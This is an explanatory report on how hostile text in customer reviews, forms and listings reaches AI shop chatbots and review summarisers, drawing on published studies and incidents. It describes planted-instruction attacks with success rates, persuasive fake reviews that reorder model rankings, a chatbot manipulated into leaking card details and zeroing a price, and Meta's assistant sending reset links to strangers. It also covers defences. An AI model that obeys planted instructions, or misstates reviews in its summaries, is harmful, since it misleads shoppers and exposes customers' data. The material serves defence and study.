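Only one of the 15 plugins gave the retrieved text to the model under the tool role, which carries the least authority. It used OpenAI's file search, which assigns that role. Seven plugins used the system role, four the assistant role and three the user role. By the April 2025 counts, the seven that used the system role were on roughly 12,900 of the 17,474 websites, and the one that used the tool role was on 557.

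When the operator's software wrongly puts a review under the system role, the review has much the same effect as the forged system messages in the previous section, but the attacker doesn't have to forge anything.

The evidence for these labels is stronger for some plugins than for others. When a plugin ran on the operator's own key, the researchers could read the labels in OpenAI's logs. They had no such logs for most of the plugins that go through a plugin company, so they set up a test chatbot to disclose its input, asked it which role a product passage had come from, and took the majority answer over five products. A model's answer about its own input is less reliable than a log, but the method was correct in their checks whenever the model cooperated. The label for the most popular plugin, which accounts for about 7,600 of the sites, comes from this method.

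Kaya and colleagues reported the risk to the makers of the two most popular plugins. Neither had done anything about it when the study appeared.

### Thirteen shops out of a hundred

To check whether shops display reviews where a crawler would find them, Kaya and colleagues randomly picked 100 online shops with working chatbots from the most popular plugin. Of these, 41 let customers post reviews or comments, and 36 displayed them on their product pages. The researchers then asked each of the 36 chatbots questions such as why a particular customer had complained about a particular product. Thirteen answered with specific details from the reviews.

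Outsiders' text was reaching the model at 13% of the shops in the sample, and at over a third of those that displayed reviews. For ethical reasons, the researchers posted nothing on these sites, so the audit did not measure how many of the chatbots would have followed a planted instruction.

The true share of exposed shops may well be higher. The researchers asked each chatbot at most five questions, and an indexed review may not be close enough to any of them to be retrieved. Several chatbots also refused to discuss specific customers, which gives those customers some privacy, but the reviews may still reach the model. The audit tested only for reviews and comments, but contact forms, social media feeds, guest posts and support threads can also bring outsiders' text into the same index.

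With a sample of 100, however, the share among all shops using this plugin could plausibly be anywhere from 8% to 21%, and it may differ for shops using other plugins.

### A planted review in a simulated shop

To measure the effect of a planted review, Kaya and colleagues gave the chatbot in their simulated water-bottle shop a web search tool. They then added a comment to a product page that instructed the chatbot to look up a rival brand, and had a simulated customer ask an ordinary question about the product. The attack counted as successful only if the chatbot searched for the rival and included links from the results in its answer.

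The researchers inserted the retrieved passage in five ways. In one, the software appended it to the system prompt, so that the operator's instructions and the passage formed a single message. In the other four, the passage arrived as a separate message under the system, assistant, user or tool role. They tried each method with and without tags marking the passage as data. They ran every combination ten times, on the same 11 models and with the same three system prompts as in their tests of typed and forged messages.

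| How the passage reached the model | Weak prompt, no tags | Weak prompt, tags | Hardened prompt, no tags | Hardened prompt, tags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Appended to the system prompt | 4.1 | 3.9 | 3.5 | 3.0 |
| Separate system message (OpenAI models only) | 3.8 | 0.8 | 2.4 | 0.2 |
| Assistant message | 1.5 | 1.8 | 1.0 | 2.1 |
| User message | 3.1 | 2.4 | 3.8 | 3.1 |
| Tool message | 1.3 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.9 |

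The figures are the average number of successful attacks out of ten. The tool role was the safest choice overall. The row for the separate system message with tags covers only OpenAI's five models, so its lower figure under the hardened prompt isn't directly comparable with the tool role's overall figure. On those five models, the tool role with tags and a hardened prompt allowed no successful attacks.

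The user role did surprisingly badly given how little authority it has, probably because the passage came right after the customer's question under the same label. The model could easily take the instruction in the passage as a second request from the customer, since a customer might plausibly want to search for another bottle brand.

Even with a hardened prompt and the tool role, the attack worked in about 5% to 10% of runs. With tags, it succeeded in 18 of 220 runs against the two hardened prompts (one general, one with an added ban on programming), all on two of the eleven models, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Without tags, GPT-4.1 Mini also failed in nine of its 20 runs.

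Tags helped OpenAI's models most, cutting successful attacks from 43 in 150 runs to seven when the passage came as a separate system message. Kaya and colleagues suggest that OpenAI may train its models to ignore commands inside text marked as data. On Gemini 2.5 Pro, however, attacks under the tool role succeeded more often with tags (21 of 30 runs) than without them (ten of 30). Hardening the system prompt could also backfire. When the passage came as a user message, the attack never succeeded on GPT-4o under the weak prompt, but it succeeded in at least nine of every ten runs under the hardened ones. The study doesn't explain this, so an operator should test such measures on the model it actually uses.

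### Why some better models did worse

When the software appended the passage to the system prompt, six of the 11 models, including GPT-4o Mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Gemini 2.0 Flash, did not carry out the planted instruction in any of their 60 runs. The other five often did, and most of them were more capable models.

| Model | Successful attacks in 60 runs, passage appended to the system prompt |
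|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 59 |
| o4-mini | 52 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 49 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 48 |
| GPT-4.1 | 13 |

Kaya and colleagues attribute this to the better models' skill at following instructions. Providers train models to obey the system prompt in detail, including anything developers add at the end. A comment appended there looks like another instruction from the operator, which a stronger model follows but a weaker one may overlook.

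The results for Claude Sonnet 4 fit this explanation well, although the experiment wasn't designed to test it and the models differ in more ways than skill. Claude Sonnet 4 followed the comment in 49 of 60 runs when the comment was part of the system prompt, but in only two of 60 when it came under the tool role, so the model could resist the instruction when it was correctly labeled.

A shop that switches to a newer model but keeps its old plugin could therefore become easier to attack. Some 2026 models scored high in IH-Benchmark against instructions planted in tool output, but this doesn't rule out the risk, because those scores apply only to text labeled as tool output.

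All these success rates come from older models and a single planted comment. In a smaller follow-up, blunter instructions sometimes worked about four times as often, so a simple attack could succeed more often than it did in the main experiment.

### Forms, tickets and other fields outsiders can fill in

Reviews are only the most visible kind of outsiders' text on a site. *Securing Web Agents with the Compile-Then-Execute Paradigm* (2026), which proposes a defence for AI agents that use websites, lists commenters, forum users, third-party sellers and advertisers among the possible attackers. It treats their text as untrusted even when the agent gets it through the site's own API. A shop that replaces its crawler with a structured product feed will therefore still be feeding outsiders' text to its chatbot if outside sellers write some of the descriptions.

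Some of these fields never appear on a public page. The security firm Praetorian found that a customer-service product was open to indirect injection. The firm lists profile fields among the places where instructions can hide from a safety check that reads only the chat. Ahmed and colleagues and ITPro both mention support tickets as another route. A shop may index old tickets because they contain good answers to common questions, but they also contain text that customers wrote. Other customers can't see these texts, so nobody outside the company will notice a planted instruction and report it.

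The security firm Noma Security found a flaw in Agentforce, Salesforce's platform for building AI agents. An attacker could put instructions into a Web-to-Lead form, which passes enquiries from a company's website into its customer records, and an agent that later read the record could leak sensitive customer data. Noma named the flaw ForcedLeak and reported it on 28 July 2025. According to The Hacker News (2025), it affected any organisation that used Agentforce with Web-to-Lead switched on and had a severity score of 9.4 out of 10.

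Infosecurity Magazine's *Critical Vulnerability in Salesforce AgentForce Exposed* reports that Salesforce fixed the flaw by enforcing a list of trusted web addresses and securing an expired domain that attackers could have exploited. Those measures restrict where stolen data can go, but they don't solve the harder problem of separating the text in the form from instructions. The case also suggests that the big support platforms may have the same flaws Kaya and colleagues found in small-business plugins, although one incident can't show how common such flaws are.

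### How much planted text is already on the web

The public web already contains instructions aimed at AI systems, but site operators placed most of the ones that researchers have found. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) reports 12,075 confirmed planted instructions from a search of about 1.2 billion web addresses in an October 2025 crawl. Users had posted 220 of them (1.8%) in comments and similar places, on 81 sites. Another 2,124 were in material that sites host for others, such as job advertisements and marketplace listings. The sites' own operators had placed the remaining 81%, often to interfere with programs that scrape their pages.

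This count is a lower bound because the researchers searched for known phrases, so they missed instructions in unusual wording and most of those in other languages. Their crawl also left out much of the content behind logins, including many of the places where support systems work. They found that customer-support agents were among the targets. In their full collection, which added pages from two other sources, only 13 instructions tried to extract data such as system prompts or secrets.

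Planted instructions tend to stay in place. Of the affected pages with an Internet Archive copy from a year earlier, 65.8% already contained one in that copy. Site operators wrote most of these instructions and had no reason to remove them, so the figure is weak evidence of how long a hostile review would stay up in a shop that moderates its reviews.

Khodayari and colleagues also tested 100 of the instructions on 13 models by asking each model to summarise the page. The models followed the instruction 3.9% of the time when they received the page as plain text and 1.1% of the time when they received the HTML. Among small models, the rate for plain text was 8%. Many of the instructions were in parts of the page that people can't see, and the HTML gave the models clues to this that are missing from plain text.

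The comparison with HTML is a little unfair, because long pages overloaded some models and about a fifth of those runs ended in errors. But a more compact version of the page that kept its structure caused far fewer errors, and attacks on it also succeeded 1.1% of the time. The difference therefore seems real, which is a problem for chatbot plugins because most of them give the model plain text. In six cases, a model pointed out the planted instruction but still followed it.

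These rates are much lower than some of those in the simulated shop. That is unsurprising, because Kaya and colleagues wrote their comment for one particular chatbot and picked the best of several versions, whereas most instructions on the open web target any scraper that reads the page.

Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* reports that Google saw a 32% rise in malicious injections between November 2025 and February 2026, though neither Google nor the security firm Forcepoint found sophisticated, coordinated campaigns. In its own account, Google says that it set social media aside for a separate study and that most of its early matches were harmless, such as articles about prompt injection. A shop that searches its reviews for suspicious phrases should expect false alarms too, though probably fewer.

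### Keeping outsiders' text out of the index

An operator can avoid most of the problem by switching off the crawler and uploading its own product descriptions and answers to common questions, which many plugins allow. Without the crawler, someone has to update those documents by hand whenever a price or delivery time changes.

Kaya and colleagues built a tool called UGCBuster for operators who want to keep crawling. It relies on the fact that websites usually put reviews and comments in their own HTML containers. The tool works before the software builds the index:

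1. It groups the text on a page by its position in the HTML structure.
2. A language model looks through each group for signs of outsiders' writing, such as usernames, dates, or questions with answers below them.
3. The tool finds the largest container that holds each set of matches, so that it marks the whole review section and not just the star ratings.
4. It gives the operator a list of these containers with sample text and a confidence score for each.

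The operator can then leave the marked text out, check it by hand, or include it under stricter formatting. The researchers tested UGCBuster on three pages from each of ten real shops, including some with outdated or irregular HTML. It found the right containers every time and wrongly marked the shop's own content only once. It cost about $0.05 a page on average, or $25 for a shop with 500 pages.

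The test covered only thirty pages, and none came from an attacker trying to fool the tool. UGCBuster's language model reads some of the text it is supposed to classify, so someone could try to write a review that passes for part of the shop's description. The study's peer reviewers also noted that nobody knows how well its defences would hold up against attackers who adapt to them. A container that belongs to the shop can also hold outsiders' words, for instance when the shop quotes customers in its product description.

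The method in *Untrusted Content Masking for Web Agents with Security Guarantees* (Nikolić, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) avoids the first of these weaknesses. It removes all text from the page before a language model receives it, so reviews can't influence the model. Only the structure remains, such as tags and the names of page elements. The model, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in the paper's tests, then writes rules for which parts of the page to mask.

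| Website | Kinds of outsiders' content correctly masked | Wrongly masked | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit | 99.3% | 0.7% | 0% |
| Booking.com | 78.4% | 15.8% | 5.8% |
| GitLab | 72.4% | 19.2% | 8.5% |

The percentages missed are small, but the misses matter more than that because each is a kind of page element, such as a type of comment box. If the rules miss the element that holds a shop's reviews, every review gets through. Booking.com was hard partly because many of its elements have meaningless names. A shop that knows its own pages can do better by writing the rules by hand. Nikolić and colleagues needed only 15 to 30 rules per site to mark all the outsiders' content on these three websites.

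Masking keeps the chatbot from answering some customers' questions that only reviews can answer, such as whether the oak table wobbles. Nikolić and colleagues let a second, isolated model read the masked text and return only a number, a date, a yes or no, or a choice from a fixed list. A planted instruction can't pass through such an answer as text, though it can make the answer wrong. The isolated model handles each review separately, so one hostile review can falsify only its own entry in a total, but someone who posts many fake reviews could still skew the result. The researchers tested this on agents that browse websites for a user, and a support chatbot would need its own version.

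Kaya and colleagues recommend always using the tool role for outsiders' text that stays in the index. Filters can add some protection if they cover more than the typed message. Ahmed and colleagues combined a filter on the customer's message, a rule that ranks retrieved text below the operator's instructions, and a check on the reply. Across GPT-4o and two open models, this cut the combined success rate of typed and planted attacks from 71.4% to 11.3%, while the best single measure cut it to 38.6%. The combination also flagged 4.8% of harmless requests, which would mean about 48 false alarms a day for a shop that handles 1,000 ordinary questions daily.

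## Summarising, ranking and answering reviews

A furniture shop can keep customer reviews out of its support chatbot, but software that summarises reviews has to read them. Shops and marketplaces use several kinds of such software, and the harm a malicious review can do depends on what the software produces and who relies on it.

| System | Takes in | Produces | Who acts on the output |
|---|---|---|---|
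| Product-page summary | All reviews of one product | Common themes, a short paragraph, or both | Shoppers |
| Shopping assistant | A shopper's request, plus listings and reviews of several products | A ranking or recommendation | The shopper |
| Complaint sorting | Reviews and support messages | A category and a level of urgency | Support staff |
| Moderation | A newly submitted review | A decision to publish, hold or reject it | The website's software or a moderator |
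| Automatic replies | One review and the shop's instructions | A reply in the shop's name | Staff who approve it, or software that posts it directly |

Most of the research concerns summaries and shopping assistants. *AI Summary Overrepresents Fake Reviews* (Zhai and Ching, 2026) lists Amazon, Walmart, Best Buy, Yelp, Apple's App Store and Google Play among the platforms that show AI summaries above customer reviews. Yelp shows keywords labelled positive or negative, the App Store shows a paragraph, and Amazon and Best Buy show both.

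Amazon's engineers, quoted by Zhai and Ching, say they summarise reviews using traditional machine learning to extract keywords and judge sentiment, and small language models to write text. The software finds the most common keywords in the reviews, labels each mention as positive or negative, and adds up the labels. A language model then turns the keywords and their overall sentiment into a paragraph. Test results for GPT-4 or Claude reading raw reviews therefore don't apply directly to Amazon. Zhai and Ching don't name the models behind the other platforms' summaries in their list. A small shop that wants its own summaries would probably rent a model and send it the reviews as text, which is riskier than Amazon's design.

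An attacker can distort any of these systems by hiding an instruction in a review, such as a command to recommend another shop. A seller can also write text that contains no instruction but gives the model reasons to prefer the seller's product. Or someone can change a summary by posting so many ordinary-looking fake reviews that they make up most of the text being summarised.

Filters for injected instructions can catch hidden instructions, but not persuasive text or fake reviews. These are the kind of input the system is meant to weigh, so a model that takes them into account is working as the operator intended.

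### One malicious review among a hundred

*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (2025), by Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, examines a product recommender. A shopper names a type of product, such as a toaster, and the software finds toasters in an online shop. A model then describes each one's benefits and drawbacks from its reviews. The model has no tools and can't buy anything, so an attacker can affect only what it writes. The attacker might plant an instruction in a review to promote one product or discredit another. A shopper might also type something that makes the recommender embarrass the company.

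The simplest design puts all the reviews into one request. Suppose the oak table has 100 reviews, of which 99 are honest and one contains an instruction to call the table dangerously unstable and recommend a rival's. If the model follows that instruction, the whole summary is wrong for every shopper who reads it. The 99 honest reviews don't prevent this, because the model doesn't decide by majority, and adding another thousand might not help either.

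One partial remedy is to make the model quote a review for every benefit and drawback it lists. Shoppers can then check the quotes, but they have to do this themselves and also find out whether a complaint comes from one customer or fifty. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues also point out that quotes in favour of the recommended product don't show why the model rejected the others, so an attack that discredits a rival product could go unnoticed.

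Their more secure design works like the isolated model that Nikolić and colleagues used for masked reviews, taking one review at a time and returning only a fixed kind of answer. For the oak table, the software could make 100 requests, each asking for a sturdiness rating from 1 to 5. Ordinary code would reject any other answer and calculate the average. If the honest ratings average 3.0 and the malicious review gets the rating $x$, the result is

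$$\frac{99 \times 3.0 + x}{100}.$$

The malicious review can lower the average to 2.98 or raise it to 3.02, but it can't affect the rival table's score. An attacker could get the same result by writing an ordinary review with an extreme opinion.

This protection depends on the fixed format. If each request returned a free-text summary instead of a number, the summary could include the malicious review's instruction, and a model that later combined the summaries would read it. With numbers, the shop can safely let another model turn the averages into a paragraph.

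A malicious review also has more effect when few reviews mention the same category. If only five reviews mention sturdiness, and the four honest ones average 3.0, a malicious rating of 5 raises the average to 3.4. A shop could leave a category out of the summary until enough customers have mentioned it.

The main drawback is that someone has to choose the categories in advance. A summary with ratings for price, looks and sturdiness won't tell shoppers that the drawer sticks in damp weather. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues suggest asking a model to propose categories. To keep the design secure, the model should base them on the type of product, not on the reviews. The shop also has to pay for 100 short requests instead of one long one.

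Complaint sorting and moderation suit the same design because their output is already a choice from a short list. A malicious complaint can then cause the system to misfile it, but can't change how the system files others, provided the software processes each complaint separately. Automatic replies are harder to protect because they are free text published under the shop's name, so even a review read in isolation could make the shop publish something absurd. The shop can have staff approve each reply, or let the model choose only among replies that staff have already written.

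### Persuading a model to prefer a product

Early experiments on product rankings relied mostly on hidden instructions. *Adversarial Search Engine Optimization for Large Language Models* (Nestaas, Debenedetti and Tramèr, 2025) describes a 2024 test of Bing Copilot, Microsoft's AI search assistant. The researchers created web pages for fictitious cameras and asked Bing to choose between them and real cameras from brands such as Nikon. Bing recommended a fictitious camera 34.0% of the time without an attack and 59.4% with one, slightly more often than the real cameras (57.9%). The researchers had to tell Bing to search their website because their pages ranked too low to appear otherwise. Microsoft added protections after the researchers reported the problem in March 2024.

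Nestaas and colleagues also tested what happens when competing sellers all use the attack, with four rival products on Bing and Perplexity, another AI search engine. The sellers faced a prisoner's dilemma. Each gained by attacking, whatever the others did, but when several attacked, all of them were recommended less often than if none had.

Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *Ranking Manipulation for Conversational Search Engines*, examined what determines a model's ranking when there is no attack. They swapped product names between descriptions, using eight products in each of 50 categories. GPT-4 Turbo's rankings depended heavily on the name and very little on the description, presumably because the model had learned about well-known brands in training. All the models they tested also tended to favour products listed earlier in the request. Planted text could still move the lowest-ranked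 products up, and the attacks also worked on Perplexity.

Later tests show that an attacker can influence a model's product rankings without giving it an instruction. In *Controlling Output Rankings in LLM-Based Search via Generative Engine Optimization*, Jin, Zeng and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-4o, Claude 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok-3 sets of ten listings copied from Amazon's search results. They added text to the last listing and revised that text based on how the model ranked the product. Some of the text imitated a shopper's reasoning, and some imitated a customer review comparing the product with its rivals.

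Without the added text, the last product never reached the top five, because the models largely kept the listings in their original order. With the most effective kind of text, it came first 80.3% of the time on average and reached the top three 86.6% of the time. GPT-4o and Claude 4 responded more to the imitation reasoning, while Gemini and Grok responded more to the imitation reviews. The experiment used copied listings rather than a live shop, and all four models date from 2024 or 2025. This testing continues in benchmarks such as *GEO-Bench* (2026).

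Yu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *SCI-Defense*, applied the same attack to GPT-4o Mini, using Amazon listings and web passages, and then tried to detect it. Imitation reviews raised the share of targets in the top three from 16.5% to 66.7%. One car engine hose went from tenth place to first after the researchers added a story about a buyer who had tried several brands and found the competitors inferior.

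Several common defences miss such text. Safety classifiers look for harmful content, and a story about a hose is harmless. Filters that measure how predictable wording is can catch garbled strings, but this text is fluent. Injection detectors look for commands, and it contains none. Rewriting every listing before the model ranks them weakens the attack, but it also changes honest listings and doesn't identify the manipulated one.

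Yu and colleagues instead had a language model score each listing for five persuasion techniques: appeals to authority, claims of popularity, urgency, attacks on competitors, and a narrative that leads to a verdict. Their system flagged a listing if any score reached 0.8 out of 1 and moved it to the bottom of the ranking. It caught 96.2% of the imitation reviews and 89.6% of the imitation reasoning, and wrongly flagged 1.2% of honest texts. At that rate, it would demote about 12 honest listings over 100 searches with ten honest listings each.

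The detector did much better on Amazon listings than on web passages, where it caught only half of the imitation reasoning. It also missed listings that gained rank without using arguments, for example by packing in search-related terms. The attackers in the test didn't know about the detector, so the results are weak evidence of how it would perform against sellers who adapt to it.

The low error rate may not hold for customer reviews either. Yu and colleagues measured it on product descriptions and web passages, which seldom tell personal stories. Honest customers often describe what they tried before, criticise another brand and finish with a verdict. A shop that wants to screen reviews this way should first test the detector on reviews it knows are genuine.

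### Fake reviews in Amazon's summaries

Even when a model rates each review separately, enough fake reviews will shift the result. If 33 fake five-star ratings join the 99 honest ratings that average 3.0, the average rises to 3.5. An average gives fake and real reviews equal weight, but Zhai and Ching found evidence that Amazon's summaries give fake reviews more weight than real ones.

The likely reason is that the software looks for common themes. People who write fake reviews usually have little personal experience to draw on, so they praise the same general qualities. Zhai and Ching checked this using archived reviews by sellers and reviewers whom earlier research had identified as probably fraudulent. The fake reviews averaged 61 words, compared with 45 for the others, and were more alike. When grouped by theme, 50.4% of the fake reviews fell into a common theme, compared with 41.7% of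 the authentic ones. The share was also lower among authentic five-star reviews alone, at 44.1%.

They then examined Amazon's own summaries for 16,921 products, collected from 163 popular searches in September 2025. Nobody outside Amazon can be sure which current reviews are fake, so they used two proxies. They treated products sold by Amazon itself, about 30% of the sample, as less likely to have fake reviews, because earlier research had found that Amazon almost never buys them. They treated products graded C or lower by RateBud, a website that rates the credibility of Amazon reviews, as more likely to have them.

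| Measure | Amazon-sold products, compared with all others | Low-graded products, compared with other products not sold by Amazon |
|---|---|---|
| Keyword mentions per 100 reviews | 33, compared with 45 | 75, compared with 44 |
| Sentiment of keywords, from −1 to 1 | 0.04 lower | 0.04 higher |
| Sentiment of the paragraph, in stars | 0.07 lower | 0.10 higher |
| Gap between the paragraph's sentiment and the average rating, in stars | 0.07 lower | 0.09 higher |

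The first row counts a review twice if it mentions two keywords. The other rows compare products on the same page of search results, after adjusting for product category and customer ratings. For the paragraph figures, GPT-4.1 estimated the star rating a shopper would expect after reading each summary.

The differences in sentiment are small, at most a tenth of a star. But Zhai and Ching also compared sales ranks before and after Amazon introduced the summaries in August 2023. Amazon-sold products fell in rank by about 10% relative to others, while low-graded products rose by about 20%. Sales didn't necessarily change by the same percentages.

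Products sold by Amazon differ from others in many ways besides fake reviews, so the researchers checked whether fake reviews were the likely cause by looking at expensive products. Fake reviews of these are costly because sellers usually refund the people who buy a product to review it. Among products above $100, the difference in sentiment between Amazon-sold products and others disappeared. That supports their explanation, although cheap and expensive products could differ for other reasons.

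The RateBud comparison is weaker evidence. RateBud partly bases its grades on the text of the reviews, so it may give low grades to products whose reviews are similar and enthusiastic, and those features also make a summary more positive. The grades also date from 2025, while the sales ranks cover 2022 to 2024. However, the two groups' ranks followed similar trends before the summaries appeared, so it is less likely that the later change was already under way.

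This bias arises without any hidden instruction, and a more accurate model wouldn't fix it. Zhai and Ching argue that better extraction of common themes would make it worse. Amazon's software assesses mentions before a language model writes the summary paragraph, so one reviewer probably has little influence, but many similar reviews can still dominate the themes.

### How summaries affect buying decisions

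A small change in wording matters more if shoppers rely on it. In *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content*, Alessa, Somane and colleagues (2025) had people read either original reviews of products such as headsets and radios or AI summaries of them. According to UC San Diego's *How Much Does Chatbot Bias Influence Users?*, the 70 participants said they would buy the product in 84% of cases after reading a summary and 52% after reading the original. The difference is 32 percentage points, or about 60% in relative terms, although the university and the paper's abstract describe it as "32% more likely".

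The researchers chose summaries that had dramatically changed the tone of a review, for example from negative to positive. The result shows that such a change can affect what people say they would buy, but the study did not measure actual purchases or show that AI summaries generally increase sales by this much.

An earlier version of the study, *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?* (2025), tested four models on 1,000 Amazon reviews of electronics. Summaries by three of the models, including GPT-3.5 Turbo, changed the tone of 14.5% to 16% of the reviews. Summaries by Phi-3 Mini, a small Microsoft model, changed the tone of 34.5%. The most common change was from positive to neutral, and only 1.4% to 2.2% of reviews went from negative to positive. With GPT-3.5 Turbo, 7.9% of summaries were more positive than the review and 8.1% were more negative, so the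 errors nearly cancelled out.

These models are old or small, and each summary covered a single review, so the rates may not apply to current summaries of hundreds of reviews. The final version of the study tested more models and found that the tone changed in 26.42% of cases, averaged over product reviews and news interviews. Live Science's *Reading AI summaries makes people more likely to buy something* reports that the AI gave false answers about products 60% of the time, but that figure comes from a separate test on news stories.

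Alessa and colleagues tried 18 ways to reduce such distortions, and none worked in all cases. Making one model less likely to use negative words reduced changes in tone only from 14.5% to 13.6%, while the share of summaries that overemphasised the beginning of a review rose from 7.0% to 18.4%. A shop can't rely on a better prompt to keep its summaries faithful, but it can compare a sample of them with the original reviews and show the average rating and a link to the reviews beside each summary.

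### Why moderators can't rely on the text

Neither people nor language models can reliably identify fake reviews from the text, which makes it hard to remove them before summarising the rest. Meng, Harvey and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models as 'Hidden Persuaders'*, showed 300 people in Britain a set of 50 product reviews. Half were real Amazon reviews of home and kitchen products, and ChatGPT's o1 model had written the other half. The participants judged 50.8% correctly, about the same as guessing.

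Language models did no better, and some did worse. They tended to accept reviews as real and relied on superficial features such as length. People were more suspicious of positive reviews but especially likely to believe fake negative ones, which a seller could use against a rival. A shop that asks a general-purpose model to moderate reviews can therefore expect many fakes to get through. Meng and colleagues cite earlier work in which a model trained to detect fake reviews did well, but they also cite studies suggesting that such detectors can fail on text from an unfamiliar model.

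Discarding reviews that resemble each other isn't a simple solution either, because a threshold strict enough to remove most of the fakes would probably remove many honest reviews too. In Zhai and Ching's archived data, the average similarity was 0.20 between fake reviews and 0.17 between authentic ones, on a scale where identical texts score 1.

Meng and colleagues conclude that review systems need trustworthy proof of purchase. AI has made fake reviews almost free to write, but requiring proof of purchase means that someone must also buy the product. Amazon's experience shows that sellers can get around this by refunding the buyer, though each fake review still costs them more. A furniture shop can apply the same check to its own summaries by using only reviews linked to a completed order and counting each customer once per product.

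## Order lookups, refunds and account changes

Hostile text can make the furniture shop's chatbot misdescribe a table to a shopper. Once the shop connects the chatbot to its order and account systems, such text can also make it send a customer's address to a stranger or change an account.

When Kaya and colleagues began their study in mid-2024, most website chatbots could only write replies. By April 2025, many plugins supported tools, and a few let the chatbot run code on the server. Data that leaked from live sites suggested that operators' own tools could query databases, look up orders, recover passwords and write emails. Kaya and colleagues didn't test these tools because doing so would have interfered with real businesses, but they expect them to be at least as vulnerable as the ready-made ones.

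### Whose permissions the software uses

The model only proposes a function and its arguments. The shop's software runs the function, connecting to the order system with its own credentials. The order system grants access based on those credentials, regardless of who the visitor is. If the credentials cover every customer's orders, any valid order number the model writes will return a record, unless something in between checks whether the visitor may see it.

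Authentication establishes who the visitor is, for example with a password, and authorisation determines what that person may do. For example, a customer may see their own orders but not a neighbour's, and may change the delivery address only until the parcel leaves the warehouse. The model should be used for everything that depends on interpreting language, such as working out that "the thing with the wobbly leg" is the oak table and that the customer wants a replacement part, not a refund.

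Software can handle authentication and authorisation with fixed rules, which give the same result however the visitor words the request, whereas a model may not. If the only protection is a line in the system prompt telling the chatbot to show customers only their own orders, the operator is relying on the model for authorisation, and a visitor who manipulates it could gain access to other customers' records.

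### An order lookup built two ways

Suppose the shop's lookup tool takes a customer number and an order number, and the model supplies both. The model can only get the customer number from the conversation, where a visitor can type any number. The software may then confirm that the order belongs to that customer, but a match between two unverified numbers doesn't prove that the visitor is that customer.

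A login session avoids this. When a customer logs in, the server gives the browser a long random code and records which customer it belongs to. The browser sends the code back with each request, so the software can read the customer number from the server's record. The model never has to handle the number, and nothing the visitor types can change it.

| | The model supplies the customer number | The software takes it from the login session |
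|---|---|---|
| What the model writes | Look up order 5517 for customer 1042 | Look up order 5517 |
| What the software searches for | Order 5517 belonging to customer 1042 | Order 5517 belonging to whoever is logged in |
| Result when customer 2088 claims to be customer 1042 | Customer 1042's order | No matching order |

In the second design, the model still chooses the order number and may choose wrongly. It might confuse two orders, or a visitor might get it to try a hundred numbers. At worst, a customer sees the wrong order from their own order history.

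*Microsoft Copilot Studio Security Risk* (2025), from the security company Tenable, describes a travel-booking chatbot that its researchers built with Copilot Studio, Microsoft's product for making AI agents without programming. They gave it invented customer and card details and restrictive instructions. They also chose a lookup function that returns one reservation at a time, expecting this to limit what a visitor could see. But when they asked for three reservations by number, the model called the function three times and returned the card details for all three.

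Tenable presents its results as prompt injection, and the researchers did use an injection to make the chatbot list its tools. But opening a reservation required only a reservation number, so even a model that resisted every injection would have had little reason to refuse someone who made up a number. The function limited how many records each call returned, but it should also have checked that they belonged to the person asking.

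The lookup also returned card details that a traveller asking about a booking doesn't need. A tool should remove such fields before it sends the result to the model, because telling the model not to repeat them isn't enough. In the most popular plugin that Kaya and colleagues studied, the traffic between the chatbot and the visitor's browser included each tool's raw output, so a visitor who inspected that traffic could read everything the tool had returned, even if the chatbot's reply left it out.

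Many shops let people order without an account, so some visitors have no login session. To verify them, the shop can send a one-time code to the email address already on the order and have its software check the code the visitor enters. The model can ask for the code and pass it to that software, but it shouldn't decide where the code is sent or whether the visitor's entry is correct.

### Refunds and other changes

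A tool that changes something needs the same identity check, and also limits on what it can change. Tenable's chatbot let customers edit their reservations, including the dates and the number of guests. The edit permission covered the whole record, including the price, and the researchers got the chatbot to reduce a $1,000 charge to zero.

An instruction not to change prices would have made this harder. A function that accepts only dates and guest numbers would have made it impossible, and Tenable recommends limiting edit rights to particular fields, even if the operator has to reorganise its data to do so. For a refund on the oak table, the furniture shop could divide up the values like this:

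| Value | Where the software should get it |
|---|---|
| Customer | The login session |
| Order | The model's proposal, if the order belongs to that customer |
| Amount | The order record, up to what the customer paid |
| Destination | The payment method used for the order |
| Reason | The customer's explanation, as the model passes it on |

A login and an ownership check can confirm that a customer placed an order, but not that their reason for wanting a refund is true. A customer can falsely claim, for example, that a table arrived broken. Human support staff face the same problem, and shops already deal with it by asking for photographs or limiting what junior staff can approve. The software can apply a limit too, paying small refunds automatically and passing the rest to a person. A customer who persuades the chatbot then gets only a small refund on an order they really placed.

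A login also doesn't prove that the customer wanted the change. If a logged-in customer's question retrieves a planted review that tells the chatbot to cancel orders, the tool call will have the right customer number and a valid order, so it will pass every identity check. For cancellations, address changes and similar actions, the shop's page can show the customer the exact change and wait for the customer to click a button outside the chat. The model can't click that button, so an attacker would also have to fool the customer.

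### How strangers reset Instagram passwords

The largest known failure of this kind involved account recovery through Meta's AI support assistant, which the company introduced on Facebook and Instagram in March 2026. Meta (2026) advertised that the assistant could act on requests, including password resets, as well as answer questions. The company also began offering it to people who had lost access to their accounts, at first in selected cases in the United States and Canada. The assistant is part of Meta AI, the company's own product, and doesn't use GPT-4 or Claude.

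Meta's *Incident Notification* (2026), a letter of 5 June to Nebraska's attorney general, explains what went wrong. Someone locked out of Instagram could ask the recovery tool, High Touch Support, to email them a password reset link at an address they gave. The system should have compared that address with the one on the account and rejected the request if they didn't match. It didn't do this properly, and sent links to addresses that had never been connected with the account.

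Anyone who received a link could set a new password. They could then log in unless the account's owner had turned on two-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity, such as a code sent to the owner's phone.

The company's entry in the Maine Attorney General's *Data Breach Notices* (2026) dates the start of the breach to 17 April and its discovery to 31 May, just over six weeks later. Some people may have known of the flaw earlier. According to Quartz (2026), people were discussing it on Telegram as early as March, when Meta launched the assistant widely.

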